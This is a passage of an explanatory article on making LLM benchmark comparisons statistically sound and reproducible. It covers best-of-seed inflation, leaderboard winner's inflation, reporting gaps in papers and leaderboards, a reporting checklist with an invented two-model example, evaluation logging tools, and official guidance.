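Greedy decoding makes a score easier to repeat but not a better guide to which model is stronger. For one-letter answers, Miller suggests scoring each question by the probability the model gives the right letter. This equals the average score over an unlimited number of runs at temperature 1 and takes less compute than repeated runs.

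Evaluators usually run GPQA Diamond 8 to 32 times, according to Epoch AI. Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond* describes five unseeded attempts per question at a temperature of 0.6, pooled into 990 answers. It would be wrong to calculate the error bar for such a pooled score as if these were independent answers to 990 different questions. At a score of 60%, that would give a standard error of 1.6 points.

Epoch AI tested how much the prompt and temperature affect the scores of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, at high reasoning effort. Average scores on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant. Repeated runs with identical settings varied by about as much. That is plausible for single runs, because the best and worst of six runs are typically about six points apart when the standard deviation is 2.5 points. The benchmark's 198 questions are too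 few to rule out that the prompt or temperature changes the score by two or three points.

### Reporting the best of several seeds

Some testers run a model with several seeds and publish the highest score. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the expected gap between the highest score and the model's true average depends only on the number of runs and the standard deviation of the scores. The table shows this gap.

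| Runs | Standard deviations above the average | GPQA Diamond, in points | 3,000 questions, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 6.3 | 1.5 |

In Zhu and colleagues' data, the best of the 7B model's 64 runs scored 8.9 points above the model's average. If two teams test identical models, and one reports the best of 16 runs while the other reports a single run, the first team's score has a 16 in 17 chance of being higher, ignoring ties.

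The comparison is still biased when both teams report their best of 16 runs, because the less consistent model gains more over its average score. The 7B and 14B DeepSeek models have standard deviations of 3.2 and 2.2 points, so they gain 5.7 and 3.9 points, and the gap between them would look almost two points smaller than it is. Averaging all runs removes the bias.

Picking the best of several seeds also raises scores in other kinds of machine learning. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured this effect on 1,965 tabular datasets using AUC, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1. For random forests, which depend on random draws, picking the best of 5 seeds raised AUC by 0.012, and picking the best of 100 raised it by 0.026. For logistic regression, which gives the same result with every seed, the gain was zero. A language model that repeats its answers exactly under greedy decoding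 would also gain nothing from picking the best seed.

Tuning prompts or decoding settings on the test questions similarly inflates scores. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction. The method freezes a shortlist of configurations and randomly splits a separate set of questions in two. One part determines how much weight each configuration gets, and the other is used to score the result, so no question serves both purposes in the same split. The method repeats the split many times and averages the scores.

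Even if no team selects its seeds, the top score on a leaderboard tends to be inflated, because sorting models by score favours those that were lucky with the questions. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this inflation on 14 benchmarks, mostly of coding, customer service and open-ended answers, and found between 0.09 and 3.86 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points, and correcting for it lowers the leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3%. Seven of the 13 rises in that benchmark's top score in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points.

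Xu and colleagues estimated the inflation in the winner's score by drawing random subsets of the questions, ranking the models on each subset, and measuring how much higher each subset's winner scored there than on the full test. They scaled the result to the full number of questions. To test the method, they ranked the models on half of the questions and scored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

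## What must be reported for someone else to reproduce a comparison?

To repeat a comparison, a reader needs the exact model files, software versions, prompts, decoding settings and scoring rules. Checking the conclusion without running anything requires both models' answers to every question. Most published results include only some of this information.

### What papers and leaderboards report now

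Pape and colleagues searched more than 35,000 papers from five leading machine learning and language conferences between 2023 and 2025. They used a keyword filter and then a language model, Qwen3-235B, to narrow these to 9,018 papers whose authors had run open-weight models locally. They also used Qwen3-235B to look for links to code and the name of the inference framework.

- Of the 9,018 papers, 6,761 (75%) linked to code or a project page.
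- Of those links, 6,098 led directly to GitHub, where 460 repositories no longer existed or contained no code.
- In 3,860 repositories, a file specified the software environment, for example a list of required packages. That is 63% of the GitHub links, or 68% of the repositories that contained code.
- Of the 2,257 papers without a link, 820 (36%) named the framework.

An environment file is weak evidence that others can reproduce the work. The researchers accepted many kinds of file, including Makefiles, and did not require fixed version numbers. If a file lists "vllm" without a version, installing from it gives the current release, whose defaults may differ from those in the original experiments.

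The team also checked the language model's work by hand on 50 papers per stage. They agreed with 88% of its decisions about which papers to include, 96% of its code links and 94% of its framework names. Its inclusion errors came mostly from failing to recognise little-known open-weight models, and it sometimes missed experiments described only in an appendix, so the true number of papers is probably above 9,018. It also misclassified some low-level libraries as frameworks, so the 36% may be slightly too high.

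Leaderboards and other public results leave out even more. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Temperature was missing from 93.9% and the limit on new tokens from 95.6%. They did not check for seeds or hardware. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark reported by both the developer and an outside party, the developers' entries included none of the basic settings, and the outside parties' included 16.6% on average.

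Their data come from a public collection that Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Every Eval Ever*. Much of it was copied from papers and leaderboards, so it may lack settings that appear only in a paper's text. Authors probably omit somewhat fewer settings than these percentages suggest.

### Three aims that need different information

People use "reproduce" for three different aims.

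| Aim | What counts as success | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the outputs | The model writes the same text, token for token | Everything that can change a token, including the GPU type, the batching and each question's seed |
| Obtain the same score within error | The new average falls within the range that random variation allows | Everything that shifts the average, such as the model file, prompt, decoding settings and scoring rules, plus the number of runs and their spread |
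| Reach the same ranking | The same model leads by more than chance would explain | The same information for both models, plus their answers to every question |

An exact replay is the hardest kind of reproduction to achieve and the least useful for judging which model is better, because it repeats any mistake in the original test. For example, a replay under Ollama's old defaults would reproduce the unwanted penalty and the extra start token. Replays are useful for finding bugs and for confirming that published answers came from the stated model.

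A reader who only wants to reproduce the score doesn't need the original seeds and should use new ones. A ranking can also be tested with a different prompt or framework. If the same model still leads, the evidence for the ranking is stronger than after an exact replay. If the original gap was within the noise, a reversed order doesn't contradict the original result.

### A checklist

- The exact model file and its precision, with a checksum. This is a short code computed from the file's contents, and it changes if the file does. The model's name alone does not identify a file, and two GGUF conversions of the same weights can contain different default settings.
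- The framework and its version. Pape and colleagues found 121 frameworks that people can run on their own machines, 43 of which had gone six months without a change to their main code. A container, a packaged copy of the whole software environment, keeps an old version usable.
- The type and number of GPUs, the batch size and any caching. These affect rounding, so a replay depends on them. They matter less for an average over thousands of questions.
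- The rendered prompt, including special tokens, preferably as token numbers. Only this shows a doubled start token or an inserted date. Epoch AI compared four popular test libraries and found four different prompts for GPQA Diamond.
- Every decoding setting as the framework resolved it, including the token limit and context length. A report that lists only the requested settings leaves the rest open. The default temperature for GPQA Diamond was 0.5 in two of the libraries that Epoch AI compared and 1.0 in a third. The LM Evaluation Harness used 0 for models reached through an online interface.
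- The sampling seeds, and whether the random number generator restarts for each question. Without this, a reader can't tell whether the questions shared random numbers.
- The dataset version, the data seeds and the resulting list of questions and option orders. A recipe may not be enough. Batzner and colleagues reran a test from HELM, Stanford's evaluation suite, with the original recipe and got different questions, because the data software had changed the order of the rows. Zhu and colleagues found differences of up to 3.9 points between versions of the AIME mathematics papers that handled diagrams differently.
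- The number of runs, and whether the score is their average or the best of them.
- The scoring method and the script that extracts the answer. Batzner and colleagues recall that LLaMA 65B, an early open-weight model from Meta, scored 63.7% on MMLU in one test program and 48.8% in another.
- The treatment of unreadable answers and errors. When Epoch AI compared companies that host open-weight models, it retried failed requests up to three times and then counted them as wrong. For its regular benchmark results, it normally resolves all errors before publishing a score. In one HELM test, Batzner and colleagues found that the official answers of the Pythia models were empty and had scored zero, while the same models gave non-empty answers when run locally.
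- The score with an interval, and whether the interval covers the choice of questions or only the variation between runs.
- Both models' answers to every question. Without them, nobody can run a paired test or apply a different scoring rule.

### One comparison, reported twice

Suppose a team compares two invented models, Alder 8B and Birch 8B, on MMLU-Redux. The usual report would be one line:

"Alder 8B beats Birch 8B on MMLU-Redux, 71.8% to 70.6% (vLLM, default settings)."

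The full record starts with the details that apply to both models. All values, including the shortened checksums, are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test | MMLU-Redux, 5,700-question version, dataset checksum 7d1c…; the score includes questions labelled as faulty |
| Options and examples | Original option order, no worked examples, no data seed |
| Framework | vLLM 0.10.1, started with `--generation-config auto`; container checksum 52be… |
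| Hardware and batching | One NVIDIA H100 with 80 GB, up to 32 questions at once, prefix caching on, no deterministic mode |
| Prompt | No system message; the question, four lettered options and a request to reason and then end with "Answer:" and a letter; all rendered prompts are in the file prompts.jsonl |
| Sampling seeds | Run number × 10,000 + question number; the generator restarts for each question with that question's seed |
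| Runs | Five per model, all included in the average |
| Scoring | Generation scoring; the script takes the last letter after "Answer:"; code commit a93f… |
| Unreadable answers | Wrong, with no second attempt |
| Saved answers | Full text, extracted letter and score for all 57,000 answers, in answers.jsonl |

The other settings differ between the models because the team sent only a token limit with each request, and vLLM took the rest from each developer's file.

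| Item | Alder 8B | Birch 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | Checksum 4e7a…, BF16 | Checksum b0d2…, BF16 |
| Start tokens in the prompt | 1 | 1 |
| Requested settings | Limit of 4,096 new tokens | Limit of 4,096 new tokens |
| Resolved temperature | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Resolved top-p | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Resolved top-k | Off | 20 |
| Resolved min-p and presence penalty | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Resolved repetition penalty | 1.0 | 1.05 |
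| Context length | 32,768 | 32,768 |
| Scores of the five runs | 71.4, 72.3, 71.8, 71.5, 72.0 | 70.7, 70.1, 70.9, 71.0, 70.3 |
| Average and 95% interval | 71.8 (70.8 to 72.8) | 70.6 (69.6 to 71.6) |
| Unreadable answers per run | 23, of which 15 hit the token limit | 108, of which 91 hit the token limit |

The gap is 1.2 points, with a paired 95% interval of 0.2 to 2.2 that covers the choice of questions and the random draws.

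A reader of the one-line report can't tell that the models ran at different temperatures, or that only Birch had a repetition penalty. "Default settings" could also mean vLLM's own fallback values. The line omits the number of runs. If the team had published only its second run, the line would have read 72.3% to 70.1%, and the gap would have looked almost twice as large.

The record also shows that almost all of Alder's lead comes from finishing more of its answers in a readable form within 4,096 tokens. If the team left out the unreadable answers, Alder would score 72.1% and Birch 72.0%. Leaving them out would not necessarily be fairer, because models probably run out of tokens more often on hard questions. But someone who plans to allow longer answers would want to repeat the test with a higher limit before choosing Alder.

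This record gives a second team enough information to try to reproduce the score. Five runs of Alder with new seeds should average within about 0.7 points of 71.8%. Reproducing the original runs exactly is less certain, because the record lists no deterministic mode and vLLM may batch the questions differently.

### What test software saves automatically

Much of this record can come from the test software. Inspect, an open-source program from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), writes a log of each test to a local folder by default. The log format in UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* has fields for:

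- the name and version of the test, and its arguments, including defaults that the tester left alone;
- the location of the dataset, the question IDs and whether Inspect shuffled the questions;
- the generation settings that the tester requested, and any changes during the run;
- package versions and the commit of the test code, with a marker for uncommitted changes;
- each question's input, options, correct answer, output and score, and the number of questions that received no score.

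A separate command, described in UK AISI's *inspect log*, exports the run's configuration from such a file.

Inspect's log format has no dedicated field for the GPU or for defaults that a separate model server fills in. If a tester sends no temperature to Ollama, the log probably contains an empty temperature instead of the value Ollama used. The simplest remedy is to send every setting explicitly. Testers can record the GPU type, the server's version and its start-up command in the log's general metadata field. Unless the tester turns on full logging, Inspect keeps raw requests and responses only for errors and the first few calls to each model.

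Batzner and colleagues provide programs that convert logs from the LM Evaluation Harness, HELM and Inspect into a shared format. The format stores the source of a result, the model, the generation settings and the scores, and can link to a second file with the answers to individual questions. The converters can create that second file only if the original log contains the answers, so users of the LM Evaluation Harness should check that their logs do.

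Batzner and colleagues made most of the fields optional so that the collection could include older and incomplete results. Each record must include the name and version of the test software, but the temperature is optional. Records omit unknown settings and mark them as missing.

### Official guidance

In January 2026, NIST published a draft guide to running automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, and asked for comments until the end of March. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running tests and reporting results, according to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Adoption is voluntary. In July, NIST released a draft on public documents about AI systems more generally, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026).

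Also in July, NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, published guidance that builds on AI 800-2. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping full logs of inputs and outputs, together with the model version, provider, code commit and all settings. It also recommends that testers justify their choice of temperature, top-p and top-k. Its advice on these sampling settings doesn't mention penalties or seeds, so a tester could follow that advice closely and still leave out a repetition penalty.

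NAAIMES also recommends tuning prompts and settings on separate questions and recording which settings the testers tried and rejected. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final score. On GPQA Diamond, that would leave 40 to 59 questions for the final score. Even with 59, two models scoring around 60% would need to be about 12 points apart for the gap to be significant. For a test this short, it is better to tune on questions from another source.

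For open-weight models, Pape and colleagues ask researchers to report most of the details in the checklist, publish a score for each question, and rerun older models in the same framework if the original framework is unknown. Where feasible, they want leaderboards to test models in both a reference framework and a fast one and publish the difference. For models on hosted services, testers should report the provider, the date and any version code the service returns, because the provider can change the system without notice.

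### What it costs and where to start

Storing answers is cheap, and rerunning tests to replace lost results costs far more. At about four characters per token, the 57,000 answers in the invented comparison would take up about 140 megabytes if they averaged 600 tokens, or 2.3 gigabytes at 10,000. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the tests in their collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

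Repeated runs take the most computation, and they don't always add much precision. In the invented comparison, five runs take five times the computation of one but reduce the standard error of Alder's score only from 0.6 to 0.5 points. Deterministic modes slow each run by about a third or more and help only with replays.

NAAIMES leaves open which practices a team with few resources should put first. The cheapest steps also prevent some of the largest errors, which suggests this order:

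1. Send every decoding setting with each request, including a repetition penalty of 1.0 and a token limit, and confirm that the server accepted them. This takes a few lines of code.
2. Save the rendered prompt, seed, full answer and extracted letter for every question. Other people can then correct a scoring mistake without running the models again.
3. Record the model file's checksum, the framework version, the GPU and the start-up command, and publish a package list with fixed versions.
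4. Try a few dozen questions first and read the answers. NAAIMES also recommends comparing early results with published scores, which can expose a wrong chat template or a damaged model file. With so few questions, only a large difference means anything.
5. Run the full test once, and calculate the paired interval from the saved answers. If the gap is too small to interpret, the choice between more questions and more runs depends on how often the models change their answers.

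A small team can wait to use deterministic modes until someone needs to replay a particular answer. If the team has saved its outputs, readers can use them to check the scores and the comparison.
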